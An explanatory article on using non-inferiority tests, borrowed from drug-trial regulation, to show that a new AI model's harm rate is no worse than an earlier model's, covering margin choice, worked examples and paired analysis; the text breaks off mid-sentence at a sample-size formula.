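# Non-inferiority testing as a way to show that a new AI model is no riskier than an earlier one

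## What does a non-inferiority test show that "no significant difference" does not?

A non-inferiority test is a statistical test of whether something new is worse than something already in use by more than a fixed amount, called the non-inferiority margin. The method comes from clinical drug trials. A new antibiotic may have no prospect of outperforming the standard one, but it doesn't need to if it is cheaper or easier to take. Its maker must show that patients would lose little by switching. The investigators define "little" by setting the margin before the trial begins, and the trial succeeds only if its data rule out a loss that large.

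Medicine needed such a test because comparing a new drug with a placebo, which gives the clearest evidence that the drug works, is sometimes unethical. When a life-saving treatment already exists, a placebo trial would withhold it from some patients. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives this as the usual reason for using a non-inferiority design in *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016). Researchers instead compare the new drug with the existing one, and they have to define what counts as "about as good".

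AI developers have reason to claim that a new model (the candidate model) is no riskier than one already in use (the reference model), and the same test fits that claim, though not perfectly. Most of the medical guidance concerns benefit, and FDA expressly leaves drug safety out of its document. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) offers a closer precedent in a draft whose public consultation closed in May 2026. Its *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) defines "non-inferior safety" as showing that a treatment does not cause an unacceptably large increase in the risk of an adverse reaction. If "harmful output" replaces "adverse reaction", this is more or less the claim about the AI model.

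### What a safety evaluation produces

A safety evaluation of an AI model consists of test items, usually prompts, and a rule for scoring what the model does with them. Some prompts ask outright for help with something harmful. Others place the model in a simulated job with tools it could misuse. A grader, which may be a person, a program or another AI model, decides whether each output or action counts as harmful. The harm rate is the share of test items with a harmful score. Because a model's answers vary between runs, testers often collect many responses to the same prompt.

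*A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) contains a typical table of results. For each of ten scenarios, it lists how often three models showed the scored behaviour, over 240 or 270 responses per model. In one scenario, two of the models have rates of 2.6% and 4.1%, and the table marks the difference as "ns", for "not significant". The third model's rate is 67.4%, which is clearly different from the other two even without a statistical test. A developer comparing one release with the next will more often see two low rates that are close together, and will have to decide what they can conclude from "ns".

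Showing that a new model is no riskier than an earlier one avoids much of the difficulty of showing that it is safe. To show that a model is safe, a developer must show that its harm rate is low enough in absolute terms. This requires a way to estimate harm in the world from a rate on test prompts, even though users ask other things and ask them many millions of times. In a comparison, the reference model has a record of public use, and the developer has already accepted its risk. If both models are given the same test, some of the test's faults affect both alike. But the comparison only limits the new model's risk relative to the reference model's, so it offers little reassurance if the reference model was dangerous.

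### Two null hypotheses

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a statement that stands until the data overturn it. Write p_R for the reference model's true harm rate, p_C for the candidate's, and d = p_C − p_R for the increase. The ordinary test of a difference has these hypotheses:

- null: d = 0 (the two models are equally risky)
- alternative: d ≠ 0

The tester computes a p-value, the probability of a result at least as far from zero as the observed one if the null were true, and by convention calls the difference significant when the p-value is below 0.05. When it is larger, the tester does not reject the null but has not confirmed it either, since the test assumed it from the start. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, point out that this can happen either because there is no difference worth caring about or because there is one and the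 study was too small or too noisy to reveal it.

The non-inferiority test has a margin M, larger than zero, and reverses the starting point:

- null: d ≥ M (the candidate is worse by at least the margin)
- alternative: d < M

*Beyond Point Estimates* (Hong, Lim and Bae, 2026) writes this pair of hypotheses for a candidate and a reference machine-learning model. It uses performance scores, where higher is better, so its signs are reversed. The second null hypothesis specifically claims that the new model is unacceptably worse than the earlier one. *Through the looking glass* (Schumi and Wittes, 2011) remarks that such a hypothesis is not really "null".

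The reversal changes which mistake the tester controls. A type I error is rejecting a null hypothesis that is true, and the tester caps its probability in advance, usually at 5% or 2.5%. In the ordinary test, this means capping the probability of reporting a difference between two equally risky models. Failing to notice that the candidate is riskier matters more for safety, but in that test it is a type II error, whose probability depends on the sample size and is not capped by the procedure. In the non-inferiority test, clearing a candidate that is worse by the margin or more is the type I error, so the tester caps its probability directly. The type II error is now failing to clear an acceptable candidate. Power, the probability that a test reaches its positive conclusion when a stated true difference holds, measures how well the test avoids this error.

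### Ten harmful outputs against twelve

Suppose a developer puts 500 prompts to each model. The reference gives 10 harmful outputs (2.0%) and the candidate gives 12 (2.4%). Treat all 1,000 outputs as independent, as if each model had received its own random sample of prompts. (In practice both models usually answer the same prompts, which calls for a paired analysis.)

The observed increase is 0.4 percentage points. Its standard error, the typical size of the chance variation in such a difference, is √(0.020 × 0.980/500 + 0.024 × 0.976/500), or about 0.93 points. The increase is less than half its standard error, and the ordinary test for a difference gives a p-value of 0.67, which is not significant.

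The one-sided 95% upper limit for the increase is 0.4 + 1.645 × 0.93, or about 1.9 points. (A normally distributed quantity lies more than 1.645 standard errors above its mean 5% of the time.) The data are compatible with increases up to that limit. With a reference rate of 2.0%, the new model's harm rate could be 3.9%, nearly double, and "no significant difference" would still be an accurate report. The same calculation for the "ns" pair at 2.6% and 4.1% gives an upper limit of about 4 points for the gap between those two models.

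For the non-inferiority test, the developer compares the upper limit, 1.9 points, with the margin. The candidate passes if the margin is 2 points and fails if it is 1. The right margin depends on how much added risk is acceptable, which no calculation on these data can settle. Somebody has to choose it before seeing the data, because a margin of 2 chosen afterwards would look as if it had been picked to let the candidate pass.

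The candidate also passes only narrowly. FDA and EMA both use a one-sided type I error rate of 2.5%, and at that level the upper limit is 2.2 points, so the candidate fails. Even the 5% limit is slightly above 2.0 points when calculated with a score interval, which suits small counts better than the textbook formula. The developer therefore needs to fix the error rate and the method of calculation in advance, along with the margin.

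The two tests differ most clearly when the candidate is worse. Suppose its true harm rate is 4% and the reference's is 2%. With 500 prompts per model, the ordinary test finds no significant difference about 54% of the time. The non-inferiority test with a 2-point margin passes the same candidate only about 5% of the time, because the tester capped the chance of passing a candidate this much worse at 5%. The drawback is that the non-inferiority test can also fail a candidate that is no worse. If both models have a true harm rate of 2%, the candidate passes about 73% of the time with a 2-point margin and only about 30% of the time with a 1-point margin.

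### Reading the interval

All of these verdicts can be read from a confidence interval for the increase in harm rate. In the table, the harm rates stay at 2.0% and 2.4%, and only the number of prompts changes. The upper end of a two-sided 90% interval equals the one-sided 95% upper limit.

| Prompts per model | Harmful outputs (reference, candidate) | p-value for a difference | 90% interval for the increase, in points | Non-inferior at 2 points? | Non-inferior at 1 point? |
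|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 5, 6 | 0.76 | −1.8 to 2.6 | no | no |
| 500 | 10, 12 | 0.67 | −1.1 to 1.9 | yes | no |
| 5,000 | 100, 120 | 0.17 | −0.1 to 0.9 | yes | yes |
| 50,000 | 1,000, 1,200 | below 0.001 | 0.2 to 0.6 | yes | yes |

Non-inferiority requires only that the upper end of the interval lie below the margin. Superiority, which here means that the candidate is *less* risky, requires the whole interval to lie below zero, and no row of the table comes close to that. Schumi and Wittes explain that a tester may check for non-inferiority first and then for superiority on the same interval without any statistical penalty, because anything superior is also non-inferior.

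Equivalence is the two-sided claim that the models differ by less than the margin in either direction. The usual method is a pair of one-sided tests (TOST), one against an increase of M or more and one against a decrease of M or more. Tomek and colleagues note that at the 5% level this is the same as checking that the 90% interval lies wholly between −M and M. In drug regulation, the claim suits a generic, which should match the original and not outdo it. For risk it is usually the wrong claim, because no developer or regulator should object to a model being much safer. A candidate whose interval ran from −4 to −2.5 points would fail an equivalence test at 2 points because it reduced risk by more than the margin.

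In the last row, with 50,000 prompts per model, the candidate is non-inferior at either margin and also significantly worse than the reference. These results are consistent because the candidate is riskier by an amount smaller than either margin. Schumi and Wittes describe the same case in drug trials and warn that the opposite of "non-inferior" is "not non-inferior", never simply "inferior". When the candidate fails at the 1-point margin with 500 prompts, the developer has not shown that it is riskier, only failed to rule out an increase in risk as large as the margin. Since a model can pass despite a demonstrable increase in harm, reporting only "non-inferior" leaves out much of what the interval would show.

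### Who has to supply the evidence

In the first two rows of the table, halving the sample raises the p-value for a difference from 0.67 to 0.76, so a developer who relies on "no significant difference" benefits from testing less. In the non-inferiority test, the smaller sample widens the interval and turns a pass into a failure. The second null thus places the burden of proof on the developer, who cannot reject it with weak data.

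A letter in a veterinary journal, *Letter regarding “Prospective randomized trial comparing relapse rates in dogs”*, points out that an investigator who wants to argue that a new treatment equals the old one, and who tests only for a difference, should ideally collect very little data, because a small study is less likely to find a significant difference. Few people probably do this on purpose, but even researchers who know about non-inferiority tests commonly mistake a non-significant difference for evidence of non-inferiority. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* (Kummervold, Johnsen and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 16 studies that called themselves non-inferiority studies. Seven had only tested for a difference, found none that was significant, and claimed non-inferiority on that basis. Four had never set a margin. In psychology, *Nonsignificance misinterpreted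 as an effect’s absence in psychology* (Murphy, Merz and colleagues, 2025) estimates that only about 4% to 8% of articles whose discussion sections mention a non-significant result explicitly consider that the study may have missed a real effect.

Computing researchers have the same habit, and arguably more occasion for it, because so many of their papers claim to match an existing method with fewer resources. For such claims, *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for electrical engineers and computer scientists, recommends declaring the margin before running anything, basing it on something substantive such as a service agreement or an energy budget, and checking where the interval lies relative to the margin.

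In *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) calculate how much the choice of null hypothesis matters when one AI model replaces another. They compare two release rules. Under the first, the developer releases the new model unless the evaluation finds a significant fall in score beyond a set tolerance. Under the second, the developer releases it only if a non-inferiority test rules out a fall beyond that tolerance, and otherwise keeps the old model. In their simplest calculation, the new model's true score is 0.20 below the old model's, four times the tolerance of 0.05, and the measurement has a standard error of 0.10. The developer would release this model about 56% of the time under the first rule and less than 0.1% of the time under the second.

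Their simulations also account for the many categories that any real safety evaluation covers. The simulated candidate is better than the old model on every category but one, where it falls just beyond the tolerance. With 512 test items per category, the "no detected harm" rule releases it in 92.7% of trials when there is one category and in 99.7% when there are 32. The rate rises because a tester who checks 32 categories must require stronger evidence in each to avoid false alarms, which makes real harm harder to detect. The non-inferiority rule releases the same candidate in 2.9% and 2.6% of trials, respectively. This candidate exceeds the tolerance by only a tenth, so a test for harm would rarely detect it anyway. The calculation with the larger fall is a fairer measure of the gap between the rules, which is still very large there.

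Zhang and colleagues also show a drawback of the stricter rule. When they applied it to real models trained on a public dataset of digits, they kept the old model in every run, even when the new model's average accuracy had improved, because the samples were too small to certify anything. A developer who follows this rule with too little data has to hold back new models, sometimes including ones that are improvements.

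Regulators in other fields have accepted that drawback deliberately. The European Food Safety Authority's *Revised guidance on the risk assessment of plant protection products on bees* prescribes an equivalence test for field studies that starts from the assumption that the pesticide harms bees. The stated reason is that a pesticide reaches this stage only after simpler tests have failed to exclude a risk, so the assumption follows from what the assessors already know. A new AI model usually differs from its predecessor in ability as well as in training, and its developer is best placed to run a larger test. These are reasons to start from the same assumption with AI models, though one could dispute it when the predecessor caused little trouble.

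### A refusal probe too small for either claim

*Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in a real safety measurement. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model, on its own answers to see whether this self-training made it less likely to refuse harmful requests. In a first test with 10 prompts, the refusal rate fell by 10 percentage points, which would have agreed with earlier reports that such training erodes safety.

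They then built a larger probe of 50 prompts, on subjects from fraud to self-harm, and drew four responses to each, for a total of 200 at each stage of training. They counted a response as a refusal if a stock refusal phrase appeared near its beginning. They ran the whole probe three times on the same stored models. For the version of the method that trains on majority answers, the refusal rate fell by 1.5 points in the first run, 11.5 in the second and 0.5 in the third. The second result is statistically significant, and a team that had done only that run could have published it as a finding.

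Four responses to one prompt tend to resemble each other, so 200 responses carry less information than 200 independent ones would. Once Xu and colleagues allowed for this, the smallest change that the probe could detect with 80% power was about 11 points, slightly larger than the change of about 10 points they were looking for. They declined to claim either that self-training had eroded the model's refusals or that it had not.

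The reported bound, that any change is smaller than about 11 points, goes further than the data allow. Eleven points is the smallest change the probe could reliably detect given its size and noise, not an upper limit computed from the results. The 95% interval for the second run extends from −19.6 to −3.4 points, so that run alone leaves room for a loss of almost 20 points. A non-inferiority test would compare each run's interval with a margin of acceptable loss. With a margin of 5 points, the second and third runs both fail, even though the third run's estimate is a fall of only half a point. With a margin of 10 points, the third run passes and the second still fails, although both used the same models and the same 50 prompts. The first run can't be tested this way because it has no published interval.

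## How much extra risk should the test allow?

The third run of the refusal probe passes with a margin of 10 points and fails with a margin of 5, and its data provide no basis for choosing between them. Drug regulators have faced this choice for decades. Most of their margins limit how much less effective a new drug may be than an existing one, and they set them from how well the existing drug performed against placebo. The closer precedent for a margin on harm is the limit on heart risk that the FDA set for diabetes drugs in 2008.

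### Margins built from a drug's effect

The FDA uses two margins. M1 is the existing drug's full effect over placebo. A trial that rules out a loss of effect as large as M1 shows that the new drug has some effect, though perhaps a small one. M2 is the largest loss doctors would accept, and it cannot exceed M1. ICH E10, an international guideline on choosing control groups, also bases the margin on both statistical reasoning and clinical judgement, according to *Room for Improvement in Conducting and Reporting Non-Inferiority Randomized Controlled Trials* (Wangge, Klungel and colleagues, 2010).

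FDA's example is reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. Its maker compared it with an older drug, streptokinase. In the pooled placebo trials, streptokinase had cut mortality by 2.6 percentage points, with a 95% lower limit of 2.1. FDA used the lower limit as M1 because the estimate might overstate the benefit. It then decided that a new drug should keep at least half of this benefit, so M2 was 1.05 points. The reteplase trial ruled out a rise in mortality of that size, and FDA approved the drug.

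This is the fixed-margin method: the investigators turn the old trials into a single number and then test the new trial against it. The alternative, the synthesis method, pools the uncertainty of the old and new trials in one calculation. Let E be the old drug's estimated effect over placebo, L the loss observed in the new trial, and SE_H and SE_N the standard errors of the two. To show that the new drug has any effect at all, the methods require:

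- fixed margin: E − L > 1.96 × (SE_H + SE_N)
- synthesis: E − L > 1.96 × √(SE_H² + SE_N²)

The first condition is always harder to meet. For streptokinase, E is 2.6 and SE_H is about 0.26. If the new trial had a standard error of 0.5 points, the fixed-margin method would allow an observed loss of up to 1.1 points and the synthesis method up to 1.5. Both methods assume that the old drug still works as well as it did in the old trials (the constancy assumption), and FDA regards the fixed margin's extra strictness as some allowance for small departures from that assumption. EMA points out that investigators using the synthesis method can fix only the fraction of the effect to preserve, so they need a fixed margin if they want to argue that a loss of a given number of points is acceptable to patients.

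EFSPI, a European federation of statisticians in the drug industry, argued in its comments on FDA's 2010 draft that M1 should be enough and called the choice of M2 subjective. The choice is subjective, but FDA has a good reason for using M2. The ethical objection to a placebo group applies equally to a new drug that loses most of the old one's benefit.

The two agencies disagree about what can justify a wider M2. FDA accepts a wider margin for a drug with some important advantage, such as fewer side effects, and it concedes that cardiovascular trials seldom preserve more than half of the old drug's effect because stricter trials would be too large to run. In its draft, EMA rejects both arguments at the planning stage. It asks the company to demonstrate the advantage first and weigh it afterwards. If no feasible trial can rule out a loss that matters, EMA wants the company to admit this rather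 than pick a margin it can meet. EMA's position seems better for AI models. Developers nearly always believe the candidate is more useful than the reference, so if usefulness could widen the margin, almost every release would get a wide one.

### A limit on heart risk

For years, companies developed diabetes drugs by showing that they lowered blood sugar. Then evidence grew that some of these drugs might damage the heart. One analysis of 42 trials put the risk of a heart attack 43% higher with rosiglitazone, as FDA (2018) recounts in a background paper for its advisers. In July 2008, most members of an earlier advisory panel thought it reasonable to rule out a risk ratio somewhere between 1.2 and 1.4.

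FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (December 2008) set two limits on the risk ratio, which is the rate of serious cardiovascular events with the new drug divided by the rate in the control group. Before approval, companies were to show that the upper end of the 95% confidence interval was below 1.8. If it was between 1.3 and 1.8, they would generally have to run another trial after approval to show that it was below 1.3. The limits express how much added risk FDA would accept, first provisionally and then permanently, and the guidance doesn't derive either one from an older drug's effect. EMA's draft now recommends that safety comparisons in general also use a limit based on an acceptable increase in risk, justified on clinical grounds.

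FDA wrote that an estimated ratio of 1.5 "would not be reassuring" even if the upper limit was below 1.8. A confidence interval for a ratio is symmetric on a logarithmic scale, so an estimate of 1.5 and an upper end of 1.8 imply a lower end of 1.5²/1.8, or 1.25. Such a drug would meet the limit even though every value in the interval was an increase in risk of at least 25%.

The SAVOR-TIMI 53 trial of saxagliptin shows what else a pass can leave out. *Saxagliptin and Cardiovascular Outcomes in Patients with Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (Scirica, Bhatt and colleagues, 2013) reports on 16,492 patients who were given either saxagliptin or placebo and followed for a median of 2.1 years. The main outcome combined cardiovascular death, heart attack and ischaemic stroke (a stroke caused by a blocked vessel). It occurred in 613 patients on saxagliptin and 609 on placebo, a hazard ratio of 1.00 with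 a 95% interval from 0.89 to 1.12. (A hazard ratio is a risk ratio that takes account of when events happen.) The top of the interval was well below the limit of 1.3, so the drug passed. That limit was generous, since 7.2% of the placebo patients had such an event within two years, and a ratio of 1.3 would have meant about 22 more patients in every 1,000.

In the same trial, 3.5% of the saxagliptin patients went into hospital with heart failure, against 2.8% of the placebo patients. The hazard ratio was 1.27, with a confidence interval from 1.07 to 1.51. If the 1.3 limit had applied to heart failure, saxagliptin would have failed the test.

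The main outcome left out heart failure, but including it would have made little difference. The trial also had a broader combined outcome that included heart failure, unstable angina and operations to reopen arteries. Its hazard ratio was 1.02, with an interval from 0.94 to 1.11, because the other events were numerous and hardly differed between the groups. The increase in heart failure was visible only when it was analysed separately.

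A trial with many secondary outcomes will sometimes produce a low p-value by chance, so one such finding needs support from other evidence. FDA (2016) also considered a trial of a related drug, alogliptin, in which 3.9% of the treated patients and 3.3% of the placebo patients were hospitalized with heart failure. That difference is too small to be statistically significant by itself, but it is in the same direction as the first finding, and FDA added a heart-failure warning to the labels of both drugs. Two years later, an FDA division director wrote to the agency's advisers that all eight completed trials had shown no excess cardiovascular risk, which is true only if "cardiovascular risk" means the main outcome.

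FDA withdrew the 2008 guidance in March 2020, after a little over eleven years (Federal Register, 2020). None of the trials had found an increase in ischaemic events, and some had found a decrease. The replacement draft, FDA's *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), has no general limit on the risk ratio and instead calls for a minimum amount of exposure, including at least 4,000 patient-years in late-stage trials and 500 patients treated for two years or more. FDA's advisers had wanted the agency to require further trials after approval only where there had been a sign of risk during development. None of the eight drugs had failed on the main outcome, but the trials required by the 2008 limits had also produced the heart-failure finding, in patients of a kind that many earlier trials had excluded.

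An AI developer who pools several categories of harm runs the same risk as the saxagliptin trial. In the earlier example, the reference produced 10 harmful outputs and the candidate produced 12. If the 500 prompts included 50 from each of ten categories, both extra outputs could come from one category, such as help with cyberattacks, raising its count from 1 to 3. The pooled rate would then rise by only 0.4 percentage points, while the rate for cyberattacks would triple. Counts this small can't establish whether the risk really rose, but a margin on the pooled rate would not prompt anyone to investigate. Categories that matter separately need their own margins, and FDA's practice of demanding stricter margins for irreversible outcomes suggests that the margins should differ between categories.

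### The same arithmetic for an AI model

The nearest thing to a placebo for an AI model is the same model without its safeguards. Suppose a reference model has a harm rate of 2% with its safeguards and 40% without them. The safeguards then reduce the harm rate by 38 percentage points. Running the unprotected model in a laboratory does not endanger patients, so the developer can measure this effect in the non-inferiority test itself rather than estimate it from old trials.

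Treating the 38 points as M1 gives a margin that is useless for safety. With 500 prompts per model, a candidate with a true harm rate of 30% would pass almost every time, and the developer would have shown only that it is less harmful than a model with no protection. Preserving half of the effect, as in the cardiovascular trials, permits a harm rate of up to 21%. Even if the test preserved 90%, the candidate's harm rate could approach 5.8%, nearly three times the reference's, because a tenth of 38 points is 3.8 points.

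If p_0 is the harm rate without safeguards, p_R the reference's rate with them, and q the fraction of the effect to preserve, the largest permitted ratio of the candidate's rate to the reference's is

1 + (1 − q) × (p_0/p_R − 1).

With the numbers above, the permitted ratio is 1 + 0.1 × 19, or 2.9. If the developer improves the reference until its harm rate is 0.5%, the permitted ratio rises to 8.9. The rule therefore accepts a larger relative deterioration in the next model when the existing safeguards are better, which is surely the wrong way round.

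Working with ratios from the start does not solve this problem. FDA did so for tenecteplase, a later clot-dissolving drug, because death rates after heart attacks had been falling, which left fewer percentage points for any such drug to cut. The comparator, alteplase, cut the risk of death by at least 22%, to at most 0.78 of the placebo rate. Preserving half of that 22% reduction gives a ratio of 0.89 to placebo, so the margin for tenecteplase against alteplase was 0.89/0.78, or 1.14. The trial's upper limit was 1.104, so the drug passed. By the same method, the AI model's safeguards cut the harm rate by 95%, to 0.05 of the unprotected rate. Preserving nine-tenths of that reduction gives a ratio of 0.145, so the margin is 0.145/0.05, which is again 2.9.

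The tenecteplase margin was tight because alteplase's effect was modest. Safeguards that work at all tend to have very large effects, so a margin set as a fraction of that effect would also be large. EMA warns in its draft that a comparator's large effect does not make a large loss acceptable.

A developer can avoid the problem by setting the margin without the unprotected model and directly limiting the candidate's increase over the reference. The limit can be absolute (a maximum difference in points) or relative (a maximum ratio of candidate to reference). The table compares these limits with the preserved fractions. The third row applies the 90% to the logarithm of the ratio, which is another way to read "preserve 90%", and gives a far smaller allowance than the second row.

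| Rule | Upper bound on candidate's harm rate, reference at 2% | Extra harmful outputs per million risky requests | Upper bound on candidate's harm rate, reference at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve 50% of the effect, in points | 21% (10.5 times) | 190,000 | 20.3% (40.5 times) |
| Preserve 90% of the effect, in points | 5.8% (2.9 times) | 38,000 | 4.5% (8.9 times) |
| Preserve 90% of the effect, on a log scale | 2.7% (1.35 times) | 7,000 | 0.8% (1.55 times) |
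| Absolute margin of 1 point | 3% (1.5 times) | 10,000 | 1.5% (3 times) |
| Relative margin of 1.3 | 2.6% (1.3 times) | 6,000 | 0.65% (1.3 times) |

Unlike an absolute margin, a relative margin tightens as the reference improves. FDA gives another reason to prefer ratios, at least for cardiovascular outcomes: the ratio tends to vary less than the difference in points across groups of patients with different background rates. Something similar may hold for AI evaluations, where the harm rate depends heavily on how hostile the prompts are. If a candidate is 1.3 times as harmful as the reference on hostile prompts, it might be roughly 1.3 times as harmful on ordinary ones, even though the gap in points would shrink. But this is only a guess. A candidate could resist crude requests better than the reference and elaborate ones worse, and then no single ratio would apply to both.

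A relative margin can also obscure how much harm it allows, which is why the table includes counts. If the reference rate is 2% and a model receives a million risky requests a day that resemble the test prompts, a margin of 1.3 allows up to 6,000 more harmful outputs a day. A developer who finds that too many can set the margin from the count instead. If they would accept at most 1,000 more a day, the margin is 1,000 divided by a million, or 0.1 percentage points. At the same reference rate, this is a ratio of only 1.05. Showing that a model stays within it would take a very large test, because halving a margin roughly quadruples the number of test items needed.

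Counting harmful outputs also accounts for growth in use. If the candidate receives 1.5 million risky requests a day, the reference received 1 million, and both have a harm rate of 2%, the candidate will produce 10,000 more harmful outputs a day. The non-inferiority test would show no increase because it compares rates. The rate also doesn't measure severity. A more capable model may give an attacker more useful help each time it fails, so it can cause more harm at the same rate.

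### Fixing the margin before the test

The error rate of a non-inferiority test holds only if the margin does not depend on the results. With 500 prompts per model, a candidate that is truly 2 points worse passes a 2-point margin about 5% of the time. If the developer raises the margin to 3 points whenever the candidate fails, the candidate passes about 24% of the time. A developer willing to accept any margin can pass every candidate by setting the margin just above the upper confidence limit.

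The upper limit is still valid without a margin. The developer can report that "the increase is probably below 1.9 points" and let readers judge whether that is acceptable. But after seeing the result, the developer cannot present 1.9 points as a level they had independently found acceptable. EMA strongly discourages setting or changing margins after the fact because nobody can convincingly show that the data did not influence the choice.

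Whether the margin is a difference or a ratio matters as much as its size. The candidate with 12 harmful outputs against 10 passes at a margin of 2 percentage points, but it fails at a ratio margin of 1.3 because the one-sided 95% upper limit for the ratio is about 2.4. A developer who had not committed to one scale in advance could report only the first result. A developer could be similarly selective about whether to pool categories and which outputs to count as harmful if those choices were not fixed in advance.

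In medicine, investigators usually write down the margin before patients enter the trial. AI developers can easily test a model repeatedly during training, so by the time of the official evaluation they may have a good idea of how it will score. Setting the margin "before the results" is therefore meaningful only if it happens before any version of the candidate has run on those test items or similar ones. FDA itself set the 1.3 limit for every company, in public, before the saxagliptin trial enrolled its first patient. If an AI developer sets the margin for its own model, it should at least publish the margin beforehand or file it with someone outside the company.

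Fixing the margin early doesn't make it strict. Suppose the developer chooses 3.8 points in good faith, because this preserves 90% of the safeguards' effect. A candidate with twice the reference's harm rate then passes about half the time with 500 prompts per model, and about 95% of the time with 2,000. The candidate passes the larger test more often because the true increase, from 2% to 4%, is within the margin, and a more precise measurement is more likely to show this. The developer can truthfully report that the candidate is non-inferior, and a reader who doesn't look up the margin will take this to mean that the new model is about as safe as the old one.

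Medical journal articles often don't explain how investigators chose the margin. Of the 232 drug trials that Wangge and colleagues reviewed, 97.8% reported a margin, but only 45.7% reported how the investigators had arrived at it. In 22% of the trials, the investigators based the margin on their own assumption. About 90% of the trials concluded that the new drug was non-inferior. Generous margins may have contributed to that figure, as may the similarity of many new drugs to old ones and the reluctance of authors and journals to publish failures. The review can't separate the effects of these factors.

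### When the reference is itself too risky

A candidate can meet a narrow margin, fixed in advance, and still be dangerous because the reference model was dangerous. This is a serious objection, and the diabetes precedent doesn't answer it. Saxagliptin was compared with placebo on top of ordinary care, so "no worse" meant no worse than going without the drug. An AI candidate is compared with another AI model that has risks of its own. The developer has accepted those risks, but that may mean only that they released the model and have not yet heard of a disaster. The objection also matters for policy, since the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has provisions for models no riskier than an earlier one.

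The natural response is to add an absolute ceiling, c, on the harm rate. The candidate must then pass both the non-inferiority test and a second test, whose null hypothesis is that its harm rate is at or above c. The developer can run each test at the usual 5% error rate without correcting for multiple tests, because a candidate that is unacceptable on either count has at most a 5% chance of passing both.

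One drawback of the ceiling is the amount of data it requires. The candidate with 12 harmful outputs in 500 has an upper confidence limit of about 3.8% for its own harm rate, so it passes a ceiling of 4% but fails one of 3%. With 500 prompts, even a candidate whose true harm rate is 2% would pass a 3% ceiling only about a third of the time. The same candidate would pass the comparison with an equally risky reference, at a margin of 2 points, about 73% of the time.

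A ceiling also requires an accurate measurement of the absolute harm rate, which the comparison was meant to avoid. If the grader misses a fifth of all harmful outputs, whichever model produced them, the ratio between the two models is unaffected. But a measured rate of 2.4% then means a true rate of 3%, so a model could pass a ceiling that it actually exceeds. The developer must also explain why a 3% harm rate on test prompts is tolerable, or the ceiling is as arbitrary as a badly chosen margin.

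A ceiling can also block a candidate that is less risky than the reference. Suppose the reference has a harm rate of 2%, the candidate has a rate of 1.7%, and the ceiling is 1.5%. The candidate fails, and users stay with the riskier model. A developer who takes the ceiling seriously would have to apply it to the reference too, and restrict or withdraw a model that is already in use. A developer unwilling to do that could exempt candidates shown to be less risky than the reference, but the exemption would allow models whose risk the developer has called unacceptable.

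## How are two models compared on the same test items, and how many are needed?

The calculations so far assumed that each model answered its own random sample of 500 prompts. In practice, developers usually give both models the same prompts, which makes the comparison more precise. Some prompts are more likely than others to draw a harmful answer from almost any model, and with separate samples one model might by chance receive more of these prompts. When both models answer the same prompts, this variation affects them alike and largely cancels.

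### Counting the disagreements

A paired analysis starts from the two scores on each prompt. Suppose the reference's 10 harmful outputs and the candidate's 12 overlap like this:

| | Reference harmful | Reference not harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate harmful | a = 8 | b = 4 |
| Candidate not harmful | c = 2 | 486 |

The estimated increase in the harm rate is (b − c)/N, where N is the number of prompts. Here it is 2/500, or 0.4 percentage points, the same as before. The discordance rate, p_d, is the share of prompts on which the two scores differ, which is (b + c)/N, or 1.2%.

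The standard error can be calculated by giving each prompt a value D, which is +1 if only the candidate's output is harmful, −1 if only the reference's is, and 0 if the scores agree. The average of D is the increase, d. D² is 1 on every discordant prompt and 0 on the rest, so its average is p_d and the variance of D is p_d − d². The standard error of the estimated increase is therefore √((p_d − d²)/N). With these counts it is 0.49 points, compared with 0.93 in the unpaired calculation, and the one-sided 95% upper limit on the increase is 1.2 points instead of 1.9.

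The gain depends on how far the two models' failures overlap. In the next table, the totals stay at 10 and 12.

| Prompts on which both are harmful | Only candidate (b) | Only reference (c) | Discordance rate | Standard error, in points | Upper limit for the increase, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 10 | 4.4% | 0.94 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 8 | 6 | 2.8% | 0.75 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 4 | 2 | 1.2% | 0.49 | 1.2 |
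| 10 | 2 | 0 | 0.4% | 0.28 | 0.9 |

The first row nearly matches the unpaired result because two models with unrelated failures would rarely fail on the same prompt at these rates. In the last row, two disagreements are too few for the normal approximation, under which the candidate seems to pass even a 1-point margin. An exact calculation gives an upper limit of about 1.3 points.

### Detecting a loss and ruling one out

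The best-known test for paired scores, McNemar's test from 1947, uses only the discordant items. If two models are equally risky, each disagreement is equally likely to favor either one. The probability that four or more of six disagreements go against the candidate is then 0.34, so the 4-to-2 split in the first table is no evidence that the candidate is worse.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, use a one-sided version of this test to check whether making a model cheaper to run has reduced its accuracy. Their null hypothesis is that the altered model is as accurate as the original, so the test can detect a loss of accuracy but can't certify that there is none. It can detect small losses. When they stored part of a 70-billion-parameter model's working memory in a less precise number format, accuracy fell by 0.29 points over about 20,000 questions,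 a statistically significant drop (p = 0.025).

A non-inferiority test on the same data would give a different result. The standard error was 0.14 points, so the upper limit for the loss is about 0.5 points. The altered model would therefore pass if the margin were 1 point, even though the loss is almost certainly real.

The number of prompts on which the models agree also affects the non-inferiority test but not McNemar's test. If the six disagreements had come from 5,000 prompts, McNemar's p-value would still be 0.34, but the estimated increase would be 0.04 percentage points, with an upper limit of about 0.12. A non-inferiority margin is a share of all items, so the prompts on which the models agree count as evidence that any increase is small.

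A candidate can have a high discordance rate without being worse. Kübler and colleagues tested two altered versions of an 8-billion-parameter model that differed from the original on about 9% of questions. One lost 0.79 points of accuracy, and the other had no measurable loss. Rerunning the unaltered model changed the score on 1.3% of questions, because tiny rounding differences can change an answer. Discordance makes the net difference harder to estimate precisely, so it determines how large a test has to be.

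### The sample-size formula

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, goes beyond detection and asks whether a difference is provably smaller than a declared margin. The study concerns compressed models, which store their internal numbers (weights) less precisely to save memory. Developers often describe such a copy as equivalent to the original. The formula for the number of items is

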